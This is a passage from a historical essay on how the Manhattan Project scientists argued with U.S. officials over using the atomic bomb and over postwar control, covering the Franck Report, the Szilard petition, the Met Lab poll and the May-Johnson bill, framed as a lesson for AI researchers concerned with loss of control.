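# How the atomic scientists dealt with the defense establishment after 1945, and what AI researchers can learn from it

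## The bomb project, its scientists and the officials over them

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The U.S. Army ran it from 1942 and recruited university scientists, many of them refugees from Europe. Before the bomb was ready, some of these scientists had begun to form views about what the United States should do with it. They tried to win the government over to those views from 1945 until 1954, when J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory, lost his security clearance. The advisers among them held official posts and advised the government privately, while the campaigners, mostly younger staff, lobbied Congress and spoke to the public. Both groups had to deal with the defense establishment, which consisted of the War and Navy Departments (later the Department of Defense), the armed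 services and the civilian officials who ran them. Some AI researchers now face a related choice because they want security officials as allies against a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system that acts against their intentions.

### Why the scientists joined

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. Each split, or fission, releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can go on to split other nuclei. Physicists soon saw that such a chain reaction might run a power plant or, if uncontrolled, set off a bomb.

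Fission had been discovered in Nazi Germany, which alarmed the physicists who had fled fascism. The Hungarian Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft the letter of August 1939 that warned President Roosevelt of "extremely powerful bombs" and of German interest in them. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999), a history for the Department of Energy, recounts that Szilard and his fellow refugees Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner felt responsible for telling Americans that Hitler might get the weapon first.

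Officials shared the fear. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War from 1940 to 1945, recalled that in 1941 and 1942 he and his colleagues thought the Germans were ahead. In a wartime progress report, now at the National Security Archive, officials admitted that they knew almost nothing about the enemy's progress but suspected that Germany had a head start of as much as a year. They were wrong, because German scientists were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at its beginning, but the Allies could not be sure of this until an intelligence mission investigated in 1944.

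For the officials, however, Germany was never the whole reason. Stimson (1947) wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that the "common objective, throughout the war," was to be the first to produce an atomic weapon "and use it." That objective still held once Germany was losing, but a scientist who had joined only to forestall Hitler then had less reason to go on. Few at the bomb laboratory seem to have dwelt on the difference. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did leave in December 1944, and it is usually said that he left on principle. The blog Nuclear Secrecy cautions, though, that Rotblat himself wrote that he had kept personal matters out of his account and that they were not unimportant.

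### The Army takes over

Government work on uranium began under civilians. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution, persuaded Roosevelt to set up a National Defense Research Committee. A year later Bush became director of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and reported directly to the President. James Conant, the president of Harvard, took over the committee. By the spring of 1942 the program needed factories, and Bush negotiated the transfer of construction to the Army Corps of Engineers. That September the Army put Leslie Groves in charge. Groves was an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, and he soon became a brigadier general.

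Gosling concludes that research scientists had dominated the effort until then and afterwards "played a supporting role" in an Army construction enterprise. The project's scale supports this conclusion, since Groves and his staff spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, and Time counted 125,000 people on the project in *Atomic Age Manhattan District*. According to Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, Groves understood that the scientists' contribution was crucial but saw it as one critical component among many. Already in the autumn of 1942, physicists in Chicago were disappointed to learn that a private firm would build and operate the production plants that their research had made possible.

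The Army also took over an existing system of secrecy and tightened it. Its central rule was compartmentalization, which meant that each member of staff knew only what their own task required. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* traces the rule to 1940, when Bush's committee copied the security regulations of the Army and Navy. The civilian leaders handed the program to the Army in 1942 partly because they thought the Army was best able to keep a secret. Groves then took direct control of security, with counterintelligence officers at eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena.

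Compartmentalization worked well enough that many employees first learned what they had been making from the radio, after Hiroshima. It also kept scientists ignorant of policy. On May 5, 1943, the committee that supervised Groves discussed where to use the first bomb, and its members generally favored a concentration of the Japanese fleet. According to the minutes, quoted in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), they preferred Japan partly because they thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's special assistant, told an interviewer for IEER's *Always the Target* that the scientists had no idea of this. So for two years, people who believed they were racing Germany worked on a weapon that their superiors expected to use on Japan.

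Groves chose speed when it conflicted with secrecy. An Army investigator had suggested replacing Oppenheimer because of his past Communist associations, but in July 1943 Groves ordered a clearance for him because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project." The same associations counted against Oppenheimer in 1954.

### Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

The Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) at the University of Chicago had to prove that a chain reaction was possible and work out how to make plutonium, a man-made element that can also fuel a bomb. The physicist Arthur Compton directed it. On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team there achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a racket court under the stands of a football field.

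Oak Ridge, in east Tennessee, was a factory town. Its main plants separated uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, from the nearly identical uranium-238. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. The Army first planned housing for 13,000 people and soon raised the figure to more than 40,000. By the end of the war the site used one-seventh of the electricity produced in the country. Another plant, at Hanford in Washington State, made plutonium in quantity.

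At Los Alamos, in remote New Mexico, Oppenheimer's staff designed and assembled the bombs. Their work was the last step, so it grew more hurried as the earlier steps finished. Byers describes a race to finish in which few people stopped to ask whether they should continue once Germany's defeat was certain. The physicist Richard Feynman, asked about this near the end of his life, answered ruefully that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

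Chicago was different because the Met Lab had solved its main problems by 1944 and the urgent work had moved elsewhere. This left its scientists "more time and distance" for second thoughts, as Arms Control Wonk put it in *The Franck Report* (2011). They began to discuss what atomic energy would mean after the war. Many expected other nations to build bombs too, however well the United States guarded its secrets, and feared an arms race. At first they talked in separate groups. John Simpson, then a young physicist at the laboratory, remembered that he and his friends did not know that senior colleagues such as Szilard and the chemistry director, James Franck, were already discussing the same questions. When the younger staff organized seminars, the Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. They got around the order by booking a small room with a large anteroom, where those supposedly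 waiting could carry on the discussion.

The contrast may be less sharp than it seems, because much of the evidence for the mood at each site is recollection from decades later. Scientists at Oak Ridge also formed a discussion group in 1944 or early 1945, according to an account from Indiana University. Still, the difference in workload is well attested, and it explains Chicago's lead at least as well as any difference in conscience.

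### From the laboratory to the President

A scientist with views on policy was supposed to take them to the director of his laboratory, who answered to Groves. A Military Policy Committee, with one representative each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office, oversaw Groves. Bush hoped the committee would give scientists better access to decisions. The broadest questions went to a Top Policy Group made up of Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. From May 1943 Stimson was directly responsible to the President for the whole project, and he named Marshall, Bush, Conant and Groves as his chief advisers. Bush and Conant were therefore the only spokesmen for science with a regular place near the top.

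Less information reached officials higher up. Groves later said, in an interview transcript at the Nuclear Museum, that at one difficult stage he would not have told Stimson "anything about what really counted." Harry Truman knew even less. As a senator, he had accepted Stimson's refusal to tell him what the project was. He got his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, thirteen days after he became President on Roosevelt's death.

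With a test now only months away, Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May 1945. Its name marked it as a stopgap until Congress could create a permanent body. It had eight members:

| Member | Position in May 1945 |
|---|---|
| Henry Stimson, chairman | Secretary of War |
| George Harrison, alternate chairman | Stimson's assistant; president of an insurance company |
| James Byrnes | Private citizen representing Truman; soon Secretary of State |
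| Ralph Bard | Under Secretary of the Navy |
| William Clayton | Assistant Secretary of State |
| Vannevar Bush | Director, Office of Scientific Research and Development |
| Karl Compton | Official in Bush's office; president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Arthur Compton's brother |
| James Conant | Chairman, National Defense Research Committee; president of Harvard |

All eight members of the Interim Committee were civilians, though popular accounts sometimes call it a military committee. The confusion is understandable because Marshall and Groves attended several meetings, and *The Manhattan Project* states that Marshall "represented the military" there. Neither general was a member, and the committee's minutes for July 19 list Groves under the heading "By Invitation" (Interim Committee, 1945). A separate Target Committee, which Groves had created and which included officers,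 drew up the list of Japanese cities.

Groves later explained that the civilian committee was meant less to give advice than to show the world that the decision on the bomb came from people "well removed from the immediate influence of men in uniform," as the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes him. But Stimson, Harrison and Bard worked for the War and Navy Departments, and Bush, Conant and Karl Compton had spent the war organizing weapons research. Only Byrnes and Clayton came from outside the defense effort, and neither was a scientist.

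The committee's formal remit covered wartime controls, publicity, and recommendations on postwar research, regulation and legislation. It did not include whether or how to use the bomb, but the members took up that question within weeks. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised them: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. On May 31, Stimson urged the four to speak freely on any aspect of the subject, political as well as scientific. He also said that other scientists' suggestions could reach him and the President through the panel and the committee. Three of the four were laboratory directors, so most of the staff still had to go through the same men as before.

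The main events from the committee's first meeting to the law that settled the domestic control of atomic energy were these:

- **May 8, 1945:** Germany surrenders. The Interim Committee meets for the first time the next day.
- **June 1:** The committee recommends using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.
- **June 11:** Franck and six Met Lab colleagues finish the Franck Report, which argues against a surprise attack.
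- **June 16:** The Scientific Panel endorses direct military use, and the committee reaffirms its advice on June 21.
- **July 16:** The Army tests the first bomb in New Mexico.
- **July 17:** Szilard completes a petition to Truman.
- **July 19:** The committee discusses a draft bill for a postwar atomic energy commission.
- **August 6 and 9:** American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan accepts the Allied terms on August 14.
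- **October 3:** The May-Johnson bill, the War Department's plan for atomic energy, enters Congress.
- **Late 1945:** Scientists from the wartime laboratories found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists.
- **December 20:** Senator Brien McMahon introduces a rival bill.
- **June 14, 1946:** Bernard Baruch presents an American plan for international control to the United Nations.
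- **August 1, 1946:** Truman signs the McMahon bill, much amended, as the Atomic Energy Act. It creates the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which takes over the project's plants and laboratories on January 1, 1947.

### Private counsel and public speech

In principle, a scientist who wanted to affect policy could advise officials privately or appeal to the public. Until August 1945, scientists could only advise privately, and the influence of their advice depended on who gave it.

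The case for international control made some headway with senior officials. In September 1944 Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum on the limits of secrecy, the danger of an arms race and the need for international inspection. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that two historians trace the memorandum to Bush and Conant's worry that Roosevelt thought an Anglo-American monopoly could last. The argument evidently registered with Stimson, who by March 1945 was describing to Roosevelt two schools of thought on postwar control, one for close secrecy and one for international control with freedom of science. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in 1944 and urged them to approach other nations, including the Soviet Union, before an arms race began. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill was angry, and in September the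 two leaders rejected the idea in writing. Bohr had at least been heard, which junior physicists in Chicago could not count on.

Secrecy ruled out any public appeal. Groves later set out his rules on publication in a memoir, which the blog Isegoria excerpts in *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025). They barred anything that disclosed vital information or might attract attention to any phase of the project. Even an essay on atomic energy and world peace with no technical detail could attract attention. Nor could anyone lobby Congress about a program most of its members did not know existed. Einstein suggested to Bohr that they write to leading scientists they knew in other countries, but Bohr thought they should respect the security rules. Rotblat could not even tell his colleagues at Los Alamos why he was leaving.

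Scientists who dissented through permitted channels also took risks. The Interim Committee's agenda for May 31 included the problem of "undesirable scientists." On July 4, while Szilard was gathering signatures for his petition, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser seeking material to use against Szilard. The historical site Dannen.com reproduces the letter as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*.

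On August 6 Truman announced that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. How to build one was still secret, but now that the bomb's existence was public, scientists who had argued in private could begin to argue in newspapers and before Congress about who should control it.

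## Private warnings to officials in the Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Some of the Chicago scientists thought a private warning was the right course, not just the only one open to them. They believed that people who understood a danger before anyone else owed their government a warning, and that wartime officials would listen more readily to arguments from the national interest than to appeals to conscience.

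Szilard made the first attempt in March 1945, when he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt on the danger to American cities if other countries had the bomb. Einstein wrote to ask the President to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took the memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. By Szilard's account, which Byers quotes, Byrnes also argued from the American interest but came to the opposite conclusion, because he was worried about Soviet control of Eastern Europe and thought the bomb "would render the Russians more manageable."

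### The argument of the Franck Report

On June 2 Arthur Compton briefed the Met Lab staff on the Interim Committee, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Nine days later James Franck and six colleagues, including Szilard, finished the Franck Report, which the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch had drafted. In it they disclaimed any authority on national policy but said they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware." They then considered the ways the United States might hope to protect itself without an international agreement, and rejected each one.

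The Franck Report argued that secrecy would fail within a few years because the basic science was common knowledge. British scientists knew nearly all of it, the French could catch up quickly, and the Russians had understood the principles by 1940. After the war, the project's own staff would scatter to universities and continue related research.

The Franck Report also argued against relying on a monopoly on uranium ore. Countries friendly to the United States held the largest known deposits, but Czechoslovakia had ore too, and the Soviet Union was already mining radium. The report considered it too unlikely that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, had no large reserves of uranium. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, however, Groves considered control of ores even more important to an American nuclear monopoly than secrecy,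 and was secretly trying to buy up the world's thorium, another possible source of bomb material.

That left industrial superiority, which would give the United States more and bigger bombs. Franck's group argued that a larger stockpile would not prevent a surprise attack. An enemy could plant bombs in American cities in advance and set them off together, and a rival who feared being outgunned might be more tempted to strike first. This part of the argument has held up less well, since no nuclear power has yet struck another in this way, though people still dispute whether fear of retaliation is the reason.

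The Franck Report estimated that within ten years a bomb might contain 20 kilograms of active material and explode at 6 percent efficiency, meaning that 1.2 kilograms would split. Splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, which gives roughly the 20,000 tons stated in the report. One such bomb would destroy about 3 square miles of a city. Heavier bombs, still weighing under a ton, might destroy more than 10 square miles.

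The Franck Report also claimed that 10 tons of "atomic explosives" could destroy 500 square miles or more. If this means 10 metric tons of active material, it would be enough for 500 of the smaller bombs, which could destroy 1,500 square miles, or for fifty bombs containing 200 kilograms each, which could destroy 500 square miles at 10 square miles apiece. On that reading the claim is cautious. If the 10 tons are the weight of the finished bombs, however, there would be only about ten of them, and they would destroy little more than 100 square miles. The wording favors the first reading, but the report does not include the calculation.

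The only other protection the Franck Report offered was to scatter the country's industry and population until no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. The report acknowledged the "staggering difficulties" but still called for experts to start studying the problem at once. It also gave the area of the United States as six million square miles, about twice the true figure. A later edited version has three million. If the country would not move tens of millions of people out of its cities, the only protection left was an international agreement with real inspection.

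How urgent this was depended on how soon rivals could catch up. The Franck Report predicted that a race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of a bomb. Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and 23 days after Hiroshima. The shorter forecast was nearly right, if overcoming the head start means matching the American position of 1945.

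The forecast was right partly for a reason its authors had not given. They had reasoned from open science and the competence of Russian physicists, but the first Soviet bomb copied the Los Alamos plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow, as Schweber (2003) points out in a review of Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. This makes the forecast less impressive, but it hardly justifies the policy of secrecy, which protects a country no better against spies than against rediscovery.

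The estimate was not limited to dissenters. Herken records in *Brotherhood of the Bomb*'s *Notes for Chapter Seven* that a representative of DuPont, the company that built the plutonium works, had told Groves to expect "4 to 5 years on the Russians." Groves himself estimated twenty years or more.

### Two views of the prospects for agreement

Franck's group argued that an unannounced attack on Japan would be a mistake whether or not their hopes for international control were sound, so officials did not need to share those hopes to accept the argument.

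The Franck Report argued that if an international agreement on nuclear weapons was possible, the United States would need other nations' trust to reach it, and would lose that trust by secretly preparing a weapon of indiscriminate destruction and suddenly releasing it. The report warned that the American public might be repelled as well. It cited polls showing that Americans would disapprove of using the country's large stocks of poison gas, even to shorten the war.

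The Franck Report argued that if no agreement could be reached, an arms race would follow the first explosion, and delaying it was in the American interest. The report predicted that a new stage of production, which would turn common thorium and uranium into bomb material, would provide "a really substantial stockpile" in five or six years. Until then, it was better for rivals to work "on the basis of guesswork," without knowing that a bomb could be built. The report presented this as a calculation about future American lives, separate from any humanitarian concern.

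The Franck Report's argument is well suited to an audience of officials, but it has two weaknesses. First, silence would have gained less time than the report assumed. Letters that Herken cites show that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, was assessing reports from American laboratories in March 1945, though the scientists who wrote the report could not have known this. Second, the report was much clearer about what the government should not do in August than about what it should do. It supported a public demonstration if an international agreement was likely, but opposed even that if it was not. It also conceded that delay might lose the work its funding and arouse other nations' distrust.

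The Franck Report favored demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. America could then say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The report accepted that the bomb might still be used on Japan afterwards if the allied nations and the American public approved first, perhaps after an ultimatum telling Japan to surrender or to evacuate a named area.

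### What happened to the report in Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and Franck left it with one of Stimson's assistants. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report.

Compton complained in a covering note that the Franck Report did not mention "the probable net saving of many lives," or that without wartime use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. Herken calls the note a dissent disguised as a cover memo, and Byers considers both complaints false. She is plainly right about the saving of lives, since the report refers to it twice and argues that other losses might outweigh it, though it offers no estimate. Compton's other complaint has some force, because although a demonstration would have warned the world, the report also makes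 a case for holding no demonstration at all.

The Scientific Panel met at Los Alamos and reported to the Interim Committee on June 16. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) started from two aims, to improve international relations and to save American lives. They said that scientists disagreed, and sided with those who thought military use would improve the chances of peace, because the aim was to prevent war and not merely to abolish one weapon. They could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military questions.

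There were practical objections to a demonstration. No one had yet exploded an atomic bomb, and the physicist Robert Wilson recalled Oppenheimer objecting in 1944 that the plan could backfire if the bomb was a dud. Another Los Alamos physicist, Robert Serber, said that Oppenheimer had raised the idea with senior Army Air Force officers and found them "adamantly opposed." Both men were speaking some forty years later. But Byers notes that the invasion of Japan was not due until November 1, which left time to try a demonstration and still use the bomb if Japan fought on.

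The panel was less united than its report implies. In a memo that predates his memoirs, Compton acknowledged that its members had not agreed enough to state how or under what conditions the bomb should be used. Oppenheimer admitted in his covering letter that, because of the urgency, they had not discussed the matter as long as it deserved.

Schweber credits Herken with redating one of the panel's meetings to July 1945, shortly before the first test, when nobody could be sure that the implosion mechanism would work. Schweber thinks this changes how Oppenheimer's recommendation should be seen. But Herken still dates the written advice to June 16 in his own notes, and a July meeting could not have produced advice that the Interim Committee had already acted on in June. Either way, the panel made its recommendation before the test, so its worry about a dud was reasonable.

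On June 21 the Interim Committee sided with the panel and reaffirmed its own recommendation of June 1. The panel had also urged that Britain, Russia, France and China be told of the work beforehand and asked how they might cooperate. The committee concluded only that Truman should mention at the coming Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon, as Atomic Archive reports. On June 26 George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, sent Stimson a summary of the Chicago scientists' views that left out the proposed demonstration.

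In January 1946, as the Chicago scientists campaigned against the War Department's atomic energy bill, Rabinowitch asked for permission to publish the Franck Report. The Manhattan Project's censors required eight changes. Some were technical, such as removing references to thorium. But the censors also cut a sentence warning that surprise use of the bomb might destroy all chance of an agreement, and they softened a remark that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone." They blotted out one sentence so thoroughly that historians could not read it until Wellerstein examined an original copy in 2014. It expressed a fear that other nations might "regard us as a nascent Germany," though Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent." The sentence contained no obvious military secret, and Wellerstein concludes that the censors' motives were mostly political.

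### The Szilard petition

After helping to write an argument from expediency, Szilard tried a moral one in July. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations." He did not expect much from it, but he wanted many scientists to go on record. He reminded them that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for keeping silent, even though Germans would have risked far more by speaking out.

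In a first version of the petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), Szilard asked Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war." Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it, but Szilard never submitted it and rewrote it to win wider support. In the final text of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he conceded that atomic attacks might be effective and that the country might in some circumstances be forced to make them. He asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

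The Szilard petition differs from the Franck Report in tone, and it also does not propose a demonstration of the bomb. Szilard said in 1960 that forcing an end to the war by threatening violence was in a sense just as immoral as using it, and that he would have preferred to negotiate. Oak Ridge scientists signed their own petition, which did ask for a demonstration.

The Chicago petition lists 70 names, including Szilard, the physicist Eugene Wigner, junior chemists and a technician. Of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed the petition. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, counts about 152 signatures on three texts in the National Archives: 67 from Chicago on the final version, at least 67 from Oak Ridge and 18 on a July 13 version.

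No one at Los Alamos signed the petition, which Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate there. Teller later claimed that Oppenheimer had told him scientists should not take sides, and said he felt betrayed when he learned what the Scientific Panel had advised. The historian Martin Sherwin found signs that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

Colleagues pressed Szilard to use official channels, and he reluctantly gave the petition to Compton. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's Oak Ridge headquarters, and Nichols sent it to Groves on July 25. It reached Stimson's office on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Harrison put it in the secret file. Stimson had returned from Europe on July 30, according to Gest, who still repeats the usual excuse that he was away. Truman was still away, and he never received the petition.

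Gordon Arneson, an officer in Stimson's department, recorded the reasons in 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel. The panel had recommended the opposite of what the petitioners wanted.

The Army kept watch on the petitioners. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eight* cite a July 16 entry in Groves's diary showing that he asked for "particular vigilance" over Szilard within hours of the first test. Two later lists in the petition's file classify the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists do not prove it. The petition stayed secret until 1958. When Szilard tried to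 release it after Hiroshima, an officer explained that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project.

### The Met Lab poll

In the same weeks, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to poll its scientists. Daniels (1945) reports in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that eight section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups one at a time, and each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. The 150 people who voted were about two-thirds of the eligible academic staff.

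| Option, in condensed wording | Votes | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender" at least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15 |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan," then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46 |
| 3. Give "an experimental demonstration in this country" before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26 |
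| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons," but demonstrate them publicly | 16 | 11 |
| 5. Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2 |

Daniels's report dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18," but July 18 was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, places the vote before the July 16 test. If that is correct, Thursday, July 12, is the more likely date.

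People have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from these figures. Nichols added the first two options and found that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting." He told Groves that the scientists' papers, taken together, generally supported the existing plans. Adding options 2 and 3 gives 72 percent for a demonstration and a chance to surrender before full use. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, reports over 80 percent for a demonstration, which requires counting option 4 as well. Adding options 1 to 3 gives 87 percent who would accept military use in the end.

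All four sums are correct, but they are hard to interpret because option 2, the most popular choice, did not specify whether a "military demonstration" meant an attack on an empty stretch of coast, a naval base or a small city. Someone who chose it might have held a view close to Franck's or to the Interim Committee's. Only 15 percent chose the option nearest to what the government did, an attack with no prior demonstration. Outright opponents of military use were also a small minority, even in the laboratory where dissent was strongest. When Washington asked Compton for his own view on July 23, he said his vote was with the majority, and that the bomb should be used "no more drastically than needed to bring surrender."

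### Content, timing or channel

Rabinowitch remembered feeling that the Chicago scientists were surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall," and what happened to their papers supports his impression. Compton undercut the report when he submitted it, Harrison left out its main proposal, and the petition was filed away. The panel also gave the Interim Committee an incomplete summary. It reported that advocates of a demonstration wanted to outlaw the bomb and feared for future negotiations, which is the optimistic half of the Franck Report's argument. It omitted the half meant for people who had no faith in negotiations, that an early explosion would shorten the American lead. There is no sign that Byrnes or Stimson considered that argument.

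A better channel might not have saved the proposal. Bush and Conant had already suggested to Stimson, in a memorandum of September 1944, that the bomb might first be demonstrated over enemy territory or in the United States. Members of the Interim Committee discussed a demonstration over lunch on May 31, though nobody took notes. Ralph Bard, the Navy's representative on the committee, came to oppose using the bomb without warning. He put his dissent in writing, left his post on July 1, and met Truman to argue that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the question of invasion carefully.

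Bush, Conant and Bard had the access that Franck and Szilard lacked, but the plan did not change. The comparisons are imperfect, because Bush and Conant mentioned a demonstration as a possibility without pressing for it, and Bard's case was more about blockade and warning than about an arms race.

Timing mattered in a similar way. The Interim Committee had recommended use without warning ten days before Franck's group finished. The group may not have known this. Byers thinks Compton told senior staff that the committee existed but not what it would advise, and the Franck Report treats the question as open. Truman was at Potsdam by the date of the Szilard petition. Earlier warnings would probably have helped less than these dates suggest, because the officials' commitment to using the bomb was older than the committee. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was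 "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves replied that this would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorized the work. The two agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. Bush and Conant had made their suggestion six months before that conversation, and it had changed nothing.

Officials who heard parts of the argument disagreed with its substance. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough to end such a war. Byrnes expected the bomb to restrain the Soviet Union, not provoke it. If Groves was right that the Russians needed twenty years to build a bomb, secrecy and control of ore would protect the country for a generation, and there was little reason to give up a quick victory for an agreement. Franck's group had the better forecast, but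 they could not prove it in the summer of 1945.

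## The War Department's plan for atomic energy and the case for it

While the Chicago scientists were warning officials about the bomb's use, the War Department was preparing a bill to govern atomic energy after the war. The May-Johnson bill, as it became known, proposed to transfer the project from the Army to a new commission, though it is often remembered as the Army's attempt to keep control of atomic energy. The dispute was over who would actually run the commission.

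### From the 1944 proposal to the bill

Groves disliked spending project money on anything that would not help win the war, but others had begun to plan for peacetime by 1944. In Chicago, Arthur Compton commissioned a study of postwar atomic energy, and the Military Policy Committee commissioned another from the physicist Richard Tolman. Both studies recommended a government program covering weapons, science and industry. In July 1944 Bush, Conant and Irvin Stewart, an official in Bush's office, drafted a proposal for legislation, which Conant gave to Stimson that September. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the three men wanted a twelve-member presidential commission.

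In June 1945 the Interim Committee asked George Harrison to prepare a bill. He recruited two lawyers: Kenneth Royall, a brigadier general who assisted the Under Secretary of War, and William Marbury, a private attorney who advised the department. They started from Bush and Conant's proposal and modeled the new organization on the Manhattan Project. Their draft cut the commission to nine members and reserved four seats for officers, two each from the Army and Navy.

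Bush and Conant objected to the seats reserved for the military on July 19, three days after the first bomb test. The minutes of the Interim Committee record that both men wanted only civilians. Royall answered that military uses predominated in this field, and that Congress would probably act faster if the commission's membership reflected that. Instead, suspicion of military influence slowed the bill down in Congress. Groves thought some members should have military experience but need not represent the services. Harrison thought a military advisory board would protect the services well enough, if the President could also hand the whole field to the military in a war or threatened emergency.

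Conant was also uneasy about the commission's sweeping powers over research. He asked for a measurable threshold below which university laboratories could experiment freely, and Karl Compton suggested defining it by the energy released. Bush thought the censorship provisions were too broad and wanted the law to allow any publication that did not endanger national security. The committee generally agreed, because the United States might lose its lead if there was too much secrecy. The younger scientists who attacked the bill's secrecy and its officers in October were repeating complaints that Bush and Conant had made privately in July.

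After Hiroshima, Royall and Marbury could at last consult the Attorney General and others outside the project. Accounts differ on how well the rest of the government then reviewed their draft. *The May-Johnson Bill*, a chapter of a Department of Energy history, says the affected agencies approved it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other agency had approved it. The museum's version is probably too strong, since the State Department must have seen the draft to object that it was still working toward an international agreement.

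On October 3 Truman asked Congress to legislate on atomic energy. The same day Andrew May, chairman of the House Military Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in the House and sent it to his own committee. Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced it in the Senate, where it had to "lie on the table" instead of going to a committee (Congressional Record, 1945).

### What the bill would have created

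Under the War Department's plan, nine part-time commissioners would set policy. They would serve indefinite terms, and the President would have only limited power to remove them. In July the Interim Committee had favored paying them by the day, because it thought a salary would expose them to political pressure. Four boards of technically qualified people would advise them on military applications, industrial uses, research and medicine.

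An administrator and a deputy would have done the daily work, and the bill expressly allowed serving officers to hold these posts. The National WWII Museum says the posts were civilian and that officers could fill them only if the President declared a security threat, but other accounts mention no such condition. The bill also required the administrator to keep the deputy fully informed. Groves had advised in July that the administrator should work under general rules, without needing the commission's approval for individual decisions.

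The commission would have had sole custody of raw materials, plants, patents and technical information. It could have acquired property, run its own laboratories and regulated everyone else's. It would have run its own security system. In his message, Truman asked only for "suitable penalties" for people who broke the commission's rules (Truman Library, 1945).

Later accounts disagree about how severe the penalties were. *The May-Johnson Bill* gives ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, while the museum gives a fine of up to $100,000 or up to five years in prison. Another common version is ten years and $10,000. Some of the disagreement may come from changes to the bill. The House Military Affairs Committee held its hearings on H.R. 4280 (*Atomic energy*, 1945), but its report accompanied a bill with a new number, H.R. 4566 (*Atomic energy act of 1945*, 1945). In every version, a physicist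 who broke a security rule risked years in prison, and the commission had not yet written the rules.

### The reasons for it

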